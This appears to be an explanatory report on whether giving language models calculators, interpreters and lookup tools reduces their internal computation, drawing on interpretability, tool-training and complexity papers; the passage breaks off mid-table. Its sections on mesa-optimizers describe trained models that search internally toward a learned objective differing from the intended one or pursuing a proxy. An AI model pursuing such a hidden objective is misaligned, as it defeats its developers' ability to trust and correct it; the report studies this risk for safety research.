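# Does Tool Access Reduce the Computation Language Models Perform Internally?

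## Where a language model's computation takes place

A large language model is a neural network that reads a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, numbers) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Each run of the input through the network's layers, called a forward pass, produces one token. To write longer text, the model repeats the pass with each new token added to the input. Developers have connected these models to outside programs such as calculators, Python interpreters and equation solvers. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) defines a tool as an interface to a program that runs outside the model and that the model uses by generating calls and their arguments.

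A model with access to a calculator can answer a sum correctly without working it out itself. Models trained with calculators might lose the ability to add, keep it but seldom use it, or even get better at it, since the training also exposes them to many correct results. Which of these happens affects how well a model performs when the tool is missing. It also matters for safety, because it concerns the kinds of computation that training builds inside a network.

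### One problem in three places

A step of a calculation can happen in the network's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next), in written reasoning (the text a model produces before its answer, often called chain of thought), or in an outside program. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) includes a word problem that illustrates the difference. A bakery bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves are left?

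If the model has to answer immediately, the next token after "The answer is" must be 74. The model therefore has to pick out the four quantities, give each the right sign, and combine them in a single forward pass. An observer sees the answer but none of these steps.

With written reasoning, the model produces 93 + 39 = 132, then 200 − 132 = 68, then 68 + 6 = 74. The model still computes internally, because a forward pass has to produce the 132. Writing out the steps divides the work into smaller pieces and feeds each result back in as input, so no single pass has to do much.

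With a Python interpreter, the model writes something like `answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned`, with the four numbers assigned above it, and the interpreter returns 74. The model doesn't write the intermediate results, 132 and 68. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to plan the calculation, including working out that returned loaves are added. This is easy to get wrong. In the written-reasoning example that Gao and colleagues print, the model subtracts the 6 and arrives at 62, although its arithmetic is correct. A calculator would not have caught the error, and a program with the same wrong sign would also have returned 62.

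### Arithmetic inside the network

The layers of a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, have two main parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, asked which of these parts do the arithmetic, working mainly with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They ran two questions that differed only in their operands, with results $r$ and $r'$. They stored the output of one component during the first run, pasted it over the same component during the second, and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted from $r'$ towards $r$:

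$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1$$

Here $P$ is the probability before the paste and $P^*$ the probability after it, so a paste that changes nothing scores 0. A component with a large indirect effect (IE) carries information the answer depends on. At the last token of the question, attention in layers 11 to 18 and MLPs around layer 20 stood out.

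To test whether those MLPs hold the result or merely the operands, Stolfo and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Pasting activations from one question into the other should then have no effect if they encode the result, but should still have one if they encode the operands. The later MLPs' share of the total effect over all MLPs, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell from 40.2% to 4.4%. The effect of attention changed little. This suggests that attention carries the operands to the end of the question and the MLPs there turn them into a result.

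In the same study, Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, showed no such site in its middle-to-late MLPs on questions with three operands. After fine-tuning on a small set of these questions, it reached about 40% accuracy and the site appeared. Training a model to give the answer directly can apparently create this mechanism where it was missing.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines addition in Llama 3.1 8B at the level of single neurons. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work took place, also published a plain-language account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The model represents a number as positions on circles, with one circle for the remainder after division by each of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. To add 6 and 8, an "addition module" in layer 18 computes the sum's remainder for each circle in parallel. Modulo 2, the sum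 is 0 + 0 = 0. Modulo 5 it is 1 + 3 = 4, and modulo 10 it is 6 + 8 = 14, which leaves 4. Together, the positions identify 14. The smaller circles are useful because neighbouring numbers lie very close together on a large circle. Parity, for example, helps to tell 17 from 16 and 18.

The model uses the same module for questions that do not look like sums. For "what month is six months after August?" it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP in that layer, do most of the addition. Switching them off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other MLP neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

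Feucht and colleagues also looked at month questions that the model got wrong, such as which month is twenty months after October. When they transplanted the internal state from these questions into an ordinary addition question, the model gave the correct sum (30 in this example) in 63% of the interventions. So the model had often done the addition but failed to turn the total into a month, which makes a wrong answer weak evidence that the model didn't do the calculation.

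It is unclear how general this picture is. Feucht and colleagues studied addition in one model, and to steer its answers through the circles they had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. Goodfire concedes that this leaves the explanation incomplete. Other researchers describe arithmetic as a collection of heuristics spread over many neurons, or as a digit-by-digit process. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), which argues for the digit-by-digit account, calls a unified understanding an open problem. The evidence is better that models use the same machinery however a problem is presented. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same operations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons common to all three formats. Where a model succeeded in one format and failed in another,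 copying these neurons' activations from the successful case to the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction.

The Python result is the most relevant to tool use because it means that code can engage the same neurons as a written sum. But Naganna and colleagues had the model supply the code's answer itself. None of these experiments tested whether those neurons also compute 93 + 39 while a model writes that expression for an interpreter to run.

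### How offloading began

The interpretability studies used small numbers, with operands up to 100 in one case and numbers up to 300 in another. Language models of 2022 failed badly on large numbers, which led to offloading, or having a tool do a step that the model would otherwise do internally or in writing. Gao and colleagues called their method program-aided language models, or PAL. They showed Codex, a code-writing model from OpenAI, a few worked examples in which the solution was a Python program, had it write a program for a new problem, and ran that program. Their main comparison tested the same model with the computation done internally, in writing, and by a tool. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and GSM-Hard is the same set with one number in each problem replaced by a random integer of up to seven digits.

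| Where Codex's calculation took place | GSM8K, % solved | GSM-Hard, % solved |
|---|---|---|
| Activations only (immediate answer) | 19.7 | 5.0 |
| Written reasoning | 65.6 | 23.1 |
| Python program, run outside | 72.0 | 61.2 |

On ordinary problems, most of the gain comes from writing out the steps, and the interpreter adds about six points. With large numbers, the interpreter adds nearly forty. Gao and colleagues checked whether the large numbers had disrupted the model's planning. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the written steps were nearly the same with and without the large number, so the errors in those cases were in the arithmetic. When Codex wrote the program and then generated the output itself, without an interpreter, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K. This was only a few points more than when it answered directly, so the benefit did not come from the code format.

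Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, arrived at nearly the same method at nearly the same time. They argued that if a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will get a loop of 50 additions right only about half a percent of the time (0.9⁵⁰), while an interpreter runs the loop without error. Their gain over written reasoning averaged around 12% across the datasets they used. Their later comparison using GPT-4 is probably a better guide to how subsequent models performed. On GSM8K, written reasoning solved 92.0% of problems and programs solved 97.2%. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, where figures in the millions are common, written reasoning scored 58.2% and programs 74.0%. As models improved, the case for handing sums to an interpreter weakened much more for easy sums than for hard ones.

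Both methods used prompting alone, without changing the model's weights. Developers have since moved to reinforcement learning with tools, in which a model practises on problems with an interpreter available and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model this way that scored 67.0% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 40.0% for reinforcement learning on text alone.

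### A tool call, and what training leaves out of it

In the system that Feng and colleagues built, the model first writes ordinary reasoning. When it wants something computed, it writes code between an opening and a closing marker. The surrounding software watches for the closing marker, pauses generation as soon as it appears, and sends the code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that runs it. The output, or the error message if the code failed, then goes into the model's context between another pair of markers. Generation resumes, and the next forward pass reads the result like any other input. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. (Details vary. PAL ran its program once, at the end, and the model never saw the result; in Toolformer, an early system from 2023, the result takes the place of the call in the text.)

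In the bakery problem, the model writes the expression and generation stops. The tool's result, "74", is added to the context, and the model then writes that 74 loaves are left. Writing this last 74 requires copying but no calculation. A measurement by Stolfo and colleagues suggests how much copying and calculation differ inside a network. When they gave GPT-J questions whose answer was a number already in the prompt, the later MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the effect, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic. The experiment involved no tool calls, but reading back a tool's result is much the same task.

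Training treats the result differently from the text around it. Reinforcement learning goes back over a finished transcript and makes each token in it more or less probable, according to how well the attempt turned out. But the model did not write the result tokens. The usual remedy is a mask, which in simplified form enters the training gradient like this:

$$\nabla J \propto \sum_t m_t \, A_t \, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

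Here $\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})$ is the probability the model assigned to token $y_t$ given the tokens before it, $A_t$ measures how much better or worse than expected the attempt went, and $m_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for tokens the tool returned. *ReToolSQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, explains that the masked tokens stay visible so that later steps can build on them, but add nothing to the objective. The model therefore learns when to call the tool, what to send it and how to read what comes back, but gets no direct training in predicting the result.

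Developers have practical reasons to mask tool output from the training loss. *Tool-Star* (2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model with several tools, reports that the reward fell to its minimum soon after the mask was removed, although earlier work with a single tool had not shown this collapse. Some recent work deliberately includes such output in the loss. For example, *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) adds a loss for predicting what the environment returns, softened so that unpredictable fragments do not dominate.

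Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested the effect of the mask. They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models on 50,000 transcripts of work in a computer terminal, a supervised stage that comes before reinforcement learning and normally uses the same kind of mask. One version of each model learned only from the commands, and the other also learned from the terminal's output. Training on commands alone made the models worse at predicting terminal output than they had been before fine-tuning, and joint training prevented this. After identical reinforcement learning, the jointly trained 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of benchmark tasks at the first attempt, compared with 5.6% for the version trained on commands alone. At 8 billion parameters, the jointly trained model solved fewer tasks at the first attempt (11.0% compared with 12.3%) and led only when each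 model had several attempts.

This shows that training a model on tool calls without their results can reduce its ability to predict those results. Terminal output is mostly not arithmetic, though, so the finding is not evidence that a model trained to call a calculator loses the ability to add.

### Use, ability and pressure

The question "Does tool access reduce internal computation?" combines three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the model still does a step itself when a tool is available. The second is what the model can do when the tool is removed. The third is what training rewards and so tends to build or preserve.

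PAL shows that a model can use an ability much less without losing it. Codex passed its arithmetic to Python, but its weights had not changed, so it could still add as well as before. A test without the interpreter would have found no change in ability, even though tool-call counts would have shown a large change in use. Such a test measures tool-free accuracy, which is a model's accuracy when it has no tools but can still reason in writing. This measure can also mislead, because a model may have computed the right sum but lost it before answering, as with the months, or may have got out of the habit of working in writing.

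Any pressure to use a tool has to be inferred from the training set-up. Feng and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else. With an outcome-only reward, an answer of 74 is scored the same whether it came from activations, written steps or the interpreter, so training favours whichever route is most often right. That is likely to be the interpreter for seven-digit numbers, but a current model gets 93 + 39 right with or without it, so the reward barely distinguishes the routes. However, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned their model before reinforcement learning on solutions in which code had replaced the manual calculations, which pushes the model towards the tool regardless of the size of the numbers.

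The safety concern is that training could produce a mesa-optimizer, a model that itself runs a search, comparing candidate plans or answers and picking the best by an objective represented inside the network. That objective may differ from the one used by the base optimizer, the training process that selected the model's weights. Whether training produces a mesa-optimizer depends on whether internal search improves the model's training score, so some researchers expect access to outside computation to make one less likely. But an addition module compares no candidates and has no objective, so it is not a search. A model could therefore use a tool for all of its addition and still search internally.

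## The view that outside computation relieves the need for internal search

The main argument for expecting less internal search in models with outside help comes from a paper that predates tool-using language models. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer and asked when training would produce one. Hubinger and colleagues ran no experiments. They expected mesa-optimizers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and noted that nobody had a definition of "optimizer" precise enough to tell whether a given network was one.

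### Where the optimization comes from

Hubinger and colleagues hypothesize that a system needs some minimum amount of optimization to perform at a given level. They measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of options. For example, a delivery van can visit eight addresses in 40,320 possible orders. One bit reduces these to 20,160, and selecting a single order takes between 15 and 16 bits.

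Training can supply this optimization by selecting weights that hold good rules of thumb, such as "drive to the nearest address not yet visited". Or the trained model can supply it at run time by comparing routes once it has the addresses, which makes it a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues observe that developers used far more computation to train most models than to run them, which favours rules of thumb. Some tasks need only such rules. For example, a few are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

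In chess and Go, positions vary too much for this. The best systems in 2019 used tree search, a hand-coded program that explores possible moves and replies, and a neural network guided it towards promising moves. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that a network trained to play chess well without such a program would have to learn something like tree search internally.

Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest "hard-coded optimization", in which developers would build a search procedure into the system and have the network supply only the objective, the criterion by which the search ranks its options. The stronger the built-in search, the less searching the network has to do itself. Hubinger and colleagues say only that such architectures "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers".

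They also think built-in search could give developers more control over the system's objective. Developers could train a network only to predict the reward and leave the choice of action to the search. Training would then favour accurate predictions, even where an inaccurate one would have led to a good action. But a learned objective can still go wrong in situations unlike those in training, so the system might not pursue what its developers intended.

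*T1* (Kang, Jeong and Cho, 2025) describes a more recent system for mathematics problems with roughly this structure. A small language model wrote 64 candidate solutions to each problem, along with a short program to check the calculations in each one. A fine-tuned version of the model scored the candidates for overall soundness. Ordinary software then discarded the candidates that failed the check and picked the answer with the best combined score. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters used this way outperformed one with 8 billion that answered each problem once. The network supplied the candidates and the scores, but the final comparison took place outside it. Kang and colleagues did not examine whether a model trained within such a system searches less internally.

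### From built-in search to calculators and interpreters

Hubinger and colleagues wrote about search procedures that developers build into a system. Extending their argument to calculators and interpreters is a large step, as the van example shows. A calculator can add up the length of a route, but the model still has to find a short route by a rule of thumb or by search.

A Python interpreter can compare routes if the model writes a program that does so. The model has to supply both the search algorithm and the objective as text, whereas with hard-coded optimization the developers supply the algorithm and the network supplies the objective. A loop that tries all 40,320 orders and keeps the shortest is easy to write, and writing it doesn't require the model to compare any routes internally. But the model must have learned what a search program looks like and recognize that the problem needs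 one.

Built-in search also runs on every input, while a tool runs only when the model calls it. A tool can therefore reduce the need for internal search only if training makes calling it worthwhile.

The extension is more plausible given Hubinger and colleagues' argument that training tends to favour compact solutions and that search is often compact. In their example, a network has to get through one long maze, and a general procedure for finding paths takes up less space than a list of every turn. A training process that strongly prefers short solutions might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even though it trained on only one. If the network can call an outside path-finder, the call may be shorter than the procedure. The preference for compactness that favours internal search in a model without tools could then favour tool calls in a model with them. Hubinger and colleagues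 do not draw this conclusion, and it holds only if learning to use the tool takes up less of the network than learning to search.

### A toy model of the trade-off

Hubinger and colleagues put the choice between training and run time into a formula:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

- $N$ is the number of different situations the model faces, each of which requires a completely different policy.
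- $P$ is the total optimization that training applies, in bits. It grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps.
- $x$ is the number of bits of optimization that the trained model applies itself in each situation.
- $f(x)$ is the number of bits that training must spend to produce a model capable of $x$ bits.
- $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that gives the most optimization per situation.

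The formula divides whatever remains after $f(x)$ by $N$ because training has to spread it over all $N$ situations. It leaves $x$ undivided because the model can direct all of its own search at the current situation.

The paper doesn't specify $f$, so the numbers in this example are invented. If $f(x) = x^2$, $P = 10{,}000$ and $N = 100$, the expression becomes $100 + x - x^2/100$. A model that does no optimization of its own gets 100 bits per situation, all from training. The total is highest at $x^* = 50$, where training uses 2,500 bits to make the model an optimizer and the other 7,500 bits provide 75 per situation. The model's own 50 bits bring the total to 125. At $x = 60$ the total falls to 124, because the model's search adds 10 more bits but training provides 11 fewer.

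Diversity strongly affects $x^*$, which falls to 5 with only 10 situations and rises to 100 with 200. At 100, training devotes all its optimization power to producing the internal optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that diverse environments make training more likely to produce mesa-optimizers, but they warn that many of their simplifying assumptions are questionable. For instance, the formula assumes that an optimizer is equally hard to produce however many situations there are, and it ignores the limit that computing power places on $x$.

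The formula has no term for outside help. The extensions below, in which an outside program adds 40 bits in every situation, are this report's own illustration, not the paper's.

| Assumption | Bits per situation | Internal optimization $x$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside help | $100 + x - x^2/100$ | 50 is best | 125 |
| Outside help adds 40; training maximizes the total | $140 + x - x^2/100$ | 50 is best | 165 |
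| Outside help adds 40; training only has to reach 125 | $140 + x - x^2/100$ | 0 is enough | 140 |
| Outside help adds 40 and makes each internal bit worth 1.5 | $140 + 1.5x - x^2/100$ | 75 is best | 196.25 |

When training maximizes the total, the 40 bits add the same amount to it for every value of $x$, so the best value stays at 50. The outside help therefore does not reduce internal search.

The result changes if there is a ceiling on performance, for example because a model with 125 bits already solves every problem in the training set. Training alone provides 100 bits and the tool provides 40, so the model can reach the ceiling without internal search, at $x = 0$. But every other value of $x$ up to 100 also clears 125, so the score does not favor a model without internal search. If a model already searched before it got the tool, training on the score would not remove that ability either.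 Removing it would require something else that counts against search, such as a penalty on running time.

In the last row, outside help makes internal search more valuable. This could happen if a program checks the model's plans quickly and reliably, so that thinking of better plans improves the results more. Training then allocates 5,625 bits to the internal optimizer instead of 2,500, and $x^*$ rises to 75.

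The argument therefore works only if outside computation is a substitute for internal search rather than a complement to it. There must also be a ceiling, though not necessarily on the score. Suppose the tool and the model would carry out the same search, so that only the stronger one counts. With $x = 0$ the total is 140, and the most the model can reach by out-searching the tool is 125. Even training that maximizes the total would then drop the internal search, because there is a ceiling on how much a second search can add. The argument about built-in tree search seems to assume something like this, and it can be tested on networks trained alongside tree search.

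With an outcome-only reward, the score on easy problems has a ceiling. Once the model always solves a problem, that problem provides almost no pressure in either direction, because no attempt is better or worse than expected. Developers who want further progress have to add harder problems, which raises the level the model has to reach. Tools may also increase $N$, because a model that can operate a terminal can train on a much wider range of tasks than one that only writes text.

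### Running time and storage

A penalty on running time could discourage internal search. Hubinger and colleagues describe mesa-optimization as a shift of work from training to the trained model. If training penalizes the time the model takes to run, it becomes better to work out useful rules during training and store them in the weights than to search at run time. They also offer what they call a speculative conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

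In the worked example, a penalty of 0.4 for every internal bit lowers $x^*$ from 50 to 30. With the ceiling at 125, every value of $x$ earns the full score, so the penalty makes $x = 0$ the best choice. The effect also depends on how developers measure running time. A penalty on the number of tokens a model writes would discourage it from searching in written reasoning but would not count the time an interpreter spends on a loop, so it could lead the model to search with the tool instead.

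Hubinger and colleagues warn that if a mesa-optimizer does arise, a time penalty makes it more likely to pursue a proxy, a simpler goal that correlated with the intended one during training. They compare this to human evolution. A child that cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly reduces its chances of having children twenty years later, which takes much longer than caring directly about pain. A time penalty may therefore produce fewer internal optimizers, but ones whose objectives match the intended one less well.

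Hubinger and colleagues argue that storage, by contrast, favours mesa-optimizers, because saving and recalling intermediate results gives a model more time to complete a computation. A search too long for one forward pass can continue over many. Their example is the recurrent network, which passes activations from one step to the next. They call a network that keeps its state between tasks completely hypothetical.

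Tools give language models storage of this kind. An interpreter can hold variables between calls, and a model with access to files can write notes and read them later, even in another session if the files remain. The same sandbox can therefore replace a model's internal search or support it. In the van problem, the model could write the loop and leave the whole search to the interpreter. It could also propose one route at a time, have the interpreter measure each one, and save the lengths in a file. The interpreter then does all the arithmetic, but the model still chooses which route to try next and which to keep. If it compares several routes in its activations before proposing one, it is searching internally, and the tool makes this search more effective.

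### Looking facts up or storing them in the weights

No theorem shows that tools reduce internal search. The closest formal results concern memory and the range of problems a system can solve. *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of parameters limits how many facts a model can store in its weights. It also proves that a model of fixed size can recall any number of facts with a lookup tool.

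Odonnat (2026) gives the details in slides of the same title. A fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as an invented person, "birthplace" and "United Kingdom". If a model answers every question from its weights, the number of parameters it needs grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. If it uses a database, it only has to copy the name and attribute into a query and the result into its answer. This procedure is the same for any number of people, so adding people requires no more parameters.

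Experiments with very small models matched the theory. Houliston and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could recall at least 95% of the facts in a dataset. Without a tool, the required model size grew linearly with the number of facts, but with a database it stopped growing once the dataset passed a certain size.

Below that size, the models given a database still started by memorizing the facts. Houliston and colleagues detected this by testing them on databases they had not seen in training, where memorized facts are useless. Having a tool did not by itself stop the models from storing the answers. Only those trained on larger datasets, which held too much to memorize, switched to general lookup and learned to form proper queries. The substitution argument requires this kind of pressure to stop memorizing.

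Houliston and colleagues also fine-tuned larger models, with 135 million to 8 billion parameters. Training them to store new facts in their weights lowered their accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Training them to look the facts up instead largely preserved that accuracy and took far fewer steps. This suggests that relying on lookup for facts can protect a model's other abilities, because training has to change the weights less. But each model learned from text that either included lookups or didn't, so the experiments don't show whether a model would memorize facts or look them up if training rewarded both.

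The later conference version is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*, and the theorem covers only memory. A model can't infer a person's birthplace from their name, so it has to store each fact separately. Sums are different because they all follow from one rule. In an experiment in the slides, smaller models could memorize the facts when Houliston and colleagues made those facts more dependent on one another, which suggests that this difference matters. Odonnat lists the Python interpreter among the tools still to study.

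Kang and colleagues offer a theorem about a model that has to say whether an equation $a + b = c$ is true, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers below $M$. They conclude that, without a tool, the weights must hold an amount of information about the training examples that grows at least as fast as $M^3$. For numbers of up to three digits, $M^3$ is a billion. With a tool that checks the equation, the weights don't need to hold any information about the training examples.

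This result treats addition as a table to memorize. The proof for the tool works because the tool gives the right verdict whatever the training examples were. A network that carried out addition in its layers would do the same, so by the same reasoning it would not have to store the table either. The lower bound therefore applies to models that memorize sums. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small group of neurons does most of the addition, which suggests that real models need not memorize them. Kang and colleagues describe their setting as simplified and idealized.

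Kang and colleagues' experiment with real models is more informative. They asked Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to check calculations with three to ten three-digit numbers. Half of the calculations were correct, and the rest gave a result within 5% of the right one. With written reasoning alone, the smaller model's accuracy dropped sharply as the calculations got longer, while the larger model's stayed stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop, so the tool made up for a weakness that the larger model did not have. They only prompted already trained models, so the experiment does not show how training with a tool changes a model.

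### Tools as oracles

In complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, the standard way to represent outside help is an oracle, a black box that answers a certain type of question in one step, however hard the question is. Tiwari, Nalli and Deshpande (2026) treat tool calls as oracle calls in *Modeling Tool Use in Transformers via Computation Oracles*. They report that, under similar resource limits, transformers with tools are strictly more powerful than transformers whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length.

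Another of their results comes close to moving search outside the model. Suppose the model can query an oracle that reports whether any route for the van is shorter than a given distance. It can try 500 kilometres, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so about 20 queries are enough to find the shortest route's length among a million possible values. Tiwari and colleagues show that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can do all the work between queries, which is to keep track of the range and choose the next distance. The oracle does the hard part of determining whether a short enough route exists.

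The result shows that a shallow network with the right oracle can solve optimization problems without comparing the candidate solutions itself, but not that training would produce such a network. The oracle is also much more powerful than a calculator, because answering a query may require searching all the routes.

Zubić, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?*, found that whether a tool expands the set of problems a model can solve depends on the tool's memory. They studied recurrent models with a fixed number of bits of internal state. If a tool has a fixed, finite memory and accepts only a finite set of commands, a somewhat larger model can do without it by keeping track of the tool's state alongside its own. This takes about $\log_2 k$ extra bits for a tool with $k$ possible states. For example, replacing a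 tool that only records whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones requires about one extra bit. Such a tool may make a model more efficient, but it does not let models of this kind solve any new class of problems.

With an unlimited tape on which it can read a symbol, write a symbol, or move one cell left or right, a small fixed model can run any algorithm that a computer can run, including any search algorithm. Zubić and colleagues point out that the tape moves working memory outside the model but doesn't eliminate it. The model still carries out the steps of the algorithm, deciding after each symbol what to write and where to move. This supports Hubinger and colleagues' point that a tool used only for storage can let a model carry out searches that would otherwise exceed its memory.

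The stated requirement for absorbing a finite tool covers only working memory. It leaves out the fixed rules the model would need to imitate the tool, which a neural network would have to store in its weights. Zubić and colleagues also say that their results concern what a model can express in principle, not what it can learn. A proof that a network could do a calculator's work, or could leave a search to an oracle, does not show which of these gradient descent would find when both earn the same reward.

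## The view that models keep the ability alongside the tool

Training may leave a model able to use either the tool or its own calculation. A reward based only on outcomes does not penalize an unused ability, so if tool training destroys one, the loss is probably a side effect of changing weights that the ability shares with something else.

Most of the evidence that models keep the ability comes from experiments that take the tool away from a trained model or make the tool return wrong results.

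### Toolformer without its calculator

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, gave GPT-J five tools, including a calculator for the four basic operations. They prompted the model to insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept only those that made the text after them easier to predict:

$$\min(L_{\text{no call}},\; L_{\text{call without result}}) - L_{\text{call with result}} \;\ge\; \tau$$

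Here $L$ is the model's loss on the words that follow, which rises as its predictions get worse, and $\tau$ is a threshold. One of their examples is the sentence "Out of 1400 participants, 400 (or 29%) passed the test." A call that divides 400 by 1400 and returns 0.29 makes "29%" easier to predict, so the call stays in the text. Schick and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls.

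"Toolformer: Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Use Tools" switches the tools off after training by setting the probability of the token that opens a call to zero. It then compares this model with the original GPT-J and with a GPT-J fine-tuned on web text without tool calls, using three benchmarks of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | ASDiv, % solved | SVAMP, % solved | MAWPS, % solved |
|---|---|---|---|
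| GPT-J | 7.5 | 5.2 | 9.9 |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned without calls | 9.6 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Toolformer, calls disabled | 14.8 | 6.3 | 15.0 |
| Toolformer | 40.4 | 29.4 | 44.0 |

The full model called the calculator on 97.9% of these problems. Schick and colleagues encouraged calls by letting the model start one whenever the opening token was among the ten most likely. Without the calculator, it still solved over 50% more problems on ASDiv and MAWPS than the version fine-tuned without calls, and slightly more on SVAMP. On ASDiv it also did slightly better than GPT-3, which is about 25 times larger and solved 14.0%.

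Schick and colleagues suspect that the model improved because it had trained on many calls and their results. This is plausible because they used the standard language-modelling loss, which counts every token, and they don't mention masking the results. After "400 / 1400 →", the network was therefore trained to predict 0.29 itself, without the tool. Most current systems mask those tokens, so their models don't get this training, and Toolformer's gain is not a reason to expect a similar gain in them.

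However, the model had little of this practice, since only between 138 and 3,680 training examples contained a calculator call, depending on the threshold. Two other explanations are possible. Toolformer may have seen more numerical text than the model it was compared with, because Schick and colleagues dropped every text in which no call survived and considered calculator calls only in texts with at least three numbers. They also graded the first number in each answer, which would favour a model that had learned to produce a number promptly, even if it calculated no better.

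Toolformer mostly kept its other abilities too. With tool calls disabled, it predicted ordinary text exactly as well as the model fine-tuned without calls, and it completed factual statements slightly better. Its results on questions in other languages were mixed, although it had trained with a translation tool. It answered more Spanish questions than the comparison model (19.8% against 15.7%) but fewer German ones (11.9% against 14.9%).

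### Dividing the credit for an answer

Reinforcement learning with an outcome-only reward could push a model towards relying on its tools. If a model calls an interpreter for 93 + 39 and then answers correctly, the usual methods reinforce the whole attempt, including the needless call. Kumar, Wu and Suley (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask*, designed a training method called CARL to avoid this.

CARL divides each attempt into segments based on its tool calls. In an *invoke* segment, the model reasons and writes code, which the surrounding software runs. In an *assimilate* segment, it reads the output and writes a short extract, which replaces the raw output in its context. A *commit* segment gives the final answer. An attempt with two tool calls has five segments, and an attempt without any has only the commit segment.

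A second output of the same network, called the critic, estimates at each boundary the probability that the attempt will end in a correct answer. Each segment's credit is the change in that estimate:

$$A_k = V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k), \qquad A_{\text{final}} = R - V(s_{\text{final}})$$

$V(s_k)$ is the critic's estimate at the start of segment $k$, and the reward $R$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the estimate starts at 0.4. A search finds the right page, and the estimate rises to 0.8. The model then copies the wrong date into its extract, the estimate falls to 0.3, and the final answer is wrong. The search gets a score of +0.4, the extract −0.5 and the answer −0.3. Their sum, −0.4, is the reward minus the initial estimate. A method that gave the whole attempt a single score would also have discouraged the search.

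On an easy sum, the critic's estimate might start at 0.98. A call to the interpreter can then raise it by at most 0.02, so the call receives almost no reward. Answering correctly without the tool gives the full 0.02 to one segment, while using the tool splits the same total across three. CARL therefore stops rewarding the call for a success the model would have had anyway, though it does not penalize the call.

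This works only if the critic can estimate what the model can do without tools. Kumar and colleagues trained the critic on the model's own attempts, some with a forced tool call and some without tools. For pairs of questions where the untrained model could answer only one without tools, the critic for the 7-billion-parameter model rated that one more promising 93% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues used CARL to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on about 170,000 questions, a mix of GSM8K word problems with Python available and factual questions suited to a search engine. They compared CARL with Search-R1, an earlier method, on factual questions that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without tools at least once in five attempts. The CARL model used a tool on 38.6% of these questions and got 87.0% right, while the Search-R1 model used one on 82.6%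 and got 77.2% right. The CARL model still used a tool on 97.8% of the questions that the untrained model could not answer, so it had not become reluctant to search in general.

Kumar and colleagues then tested the models without tools. With written reasoning allowed, the larger model solved 91.6% of GSM8K problems before training and 91.4% after. The smaller one went from 85.3% to 85.6%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by no more than 0.3 points. They conclude that their way of teaching tool use does not make a model dependent on its tools.

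This is a lenient test for arithmetic. The larger CARL model solved 91.5% of a sample of GSM8K problems with Python available, practically the same as without it. Because the interpreter added almost nothing, training would have done little to reward using it for arithmetic, so the model was unlikely to lose the ability. GSM-Hard, which uses seven-digit numbers, would have been a stricter test, since an interpreter nearly tripled Codex's score on it.

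Another test used 200 factual questions that the untrained models could answer alone. Kumar and colleagues forced the CARL models to call the search tool and replaced its results.

| What the search tool returned | 7B model, % correct | 3B model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
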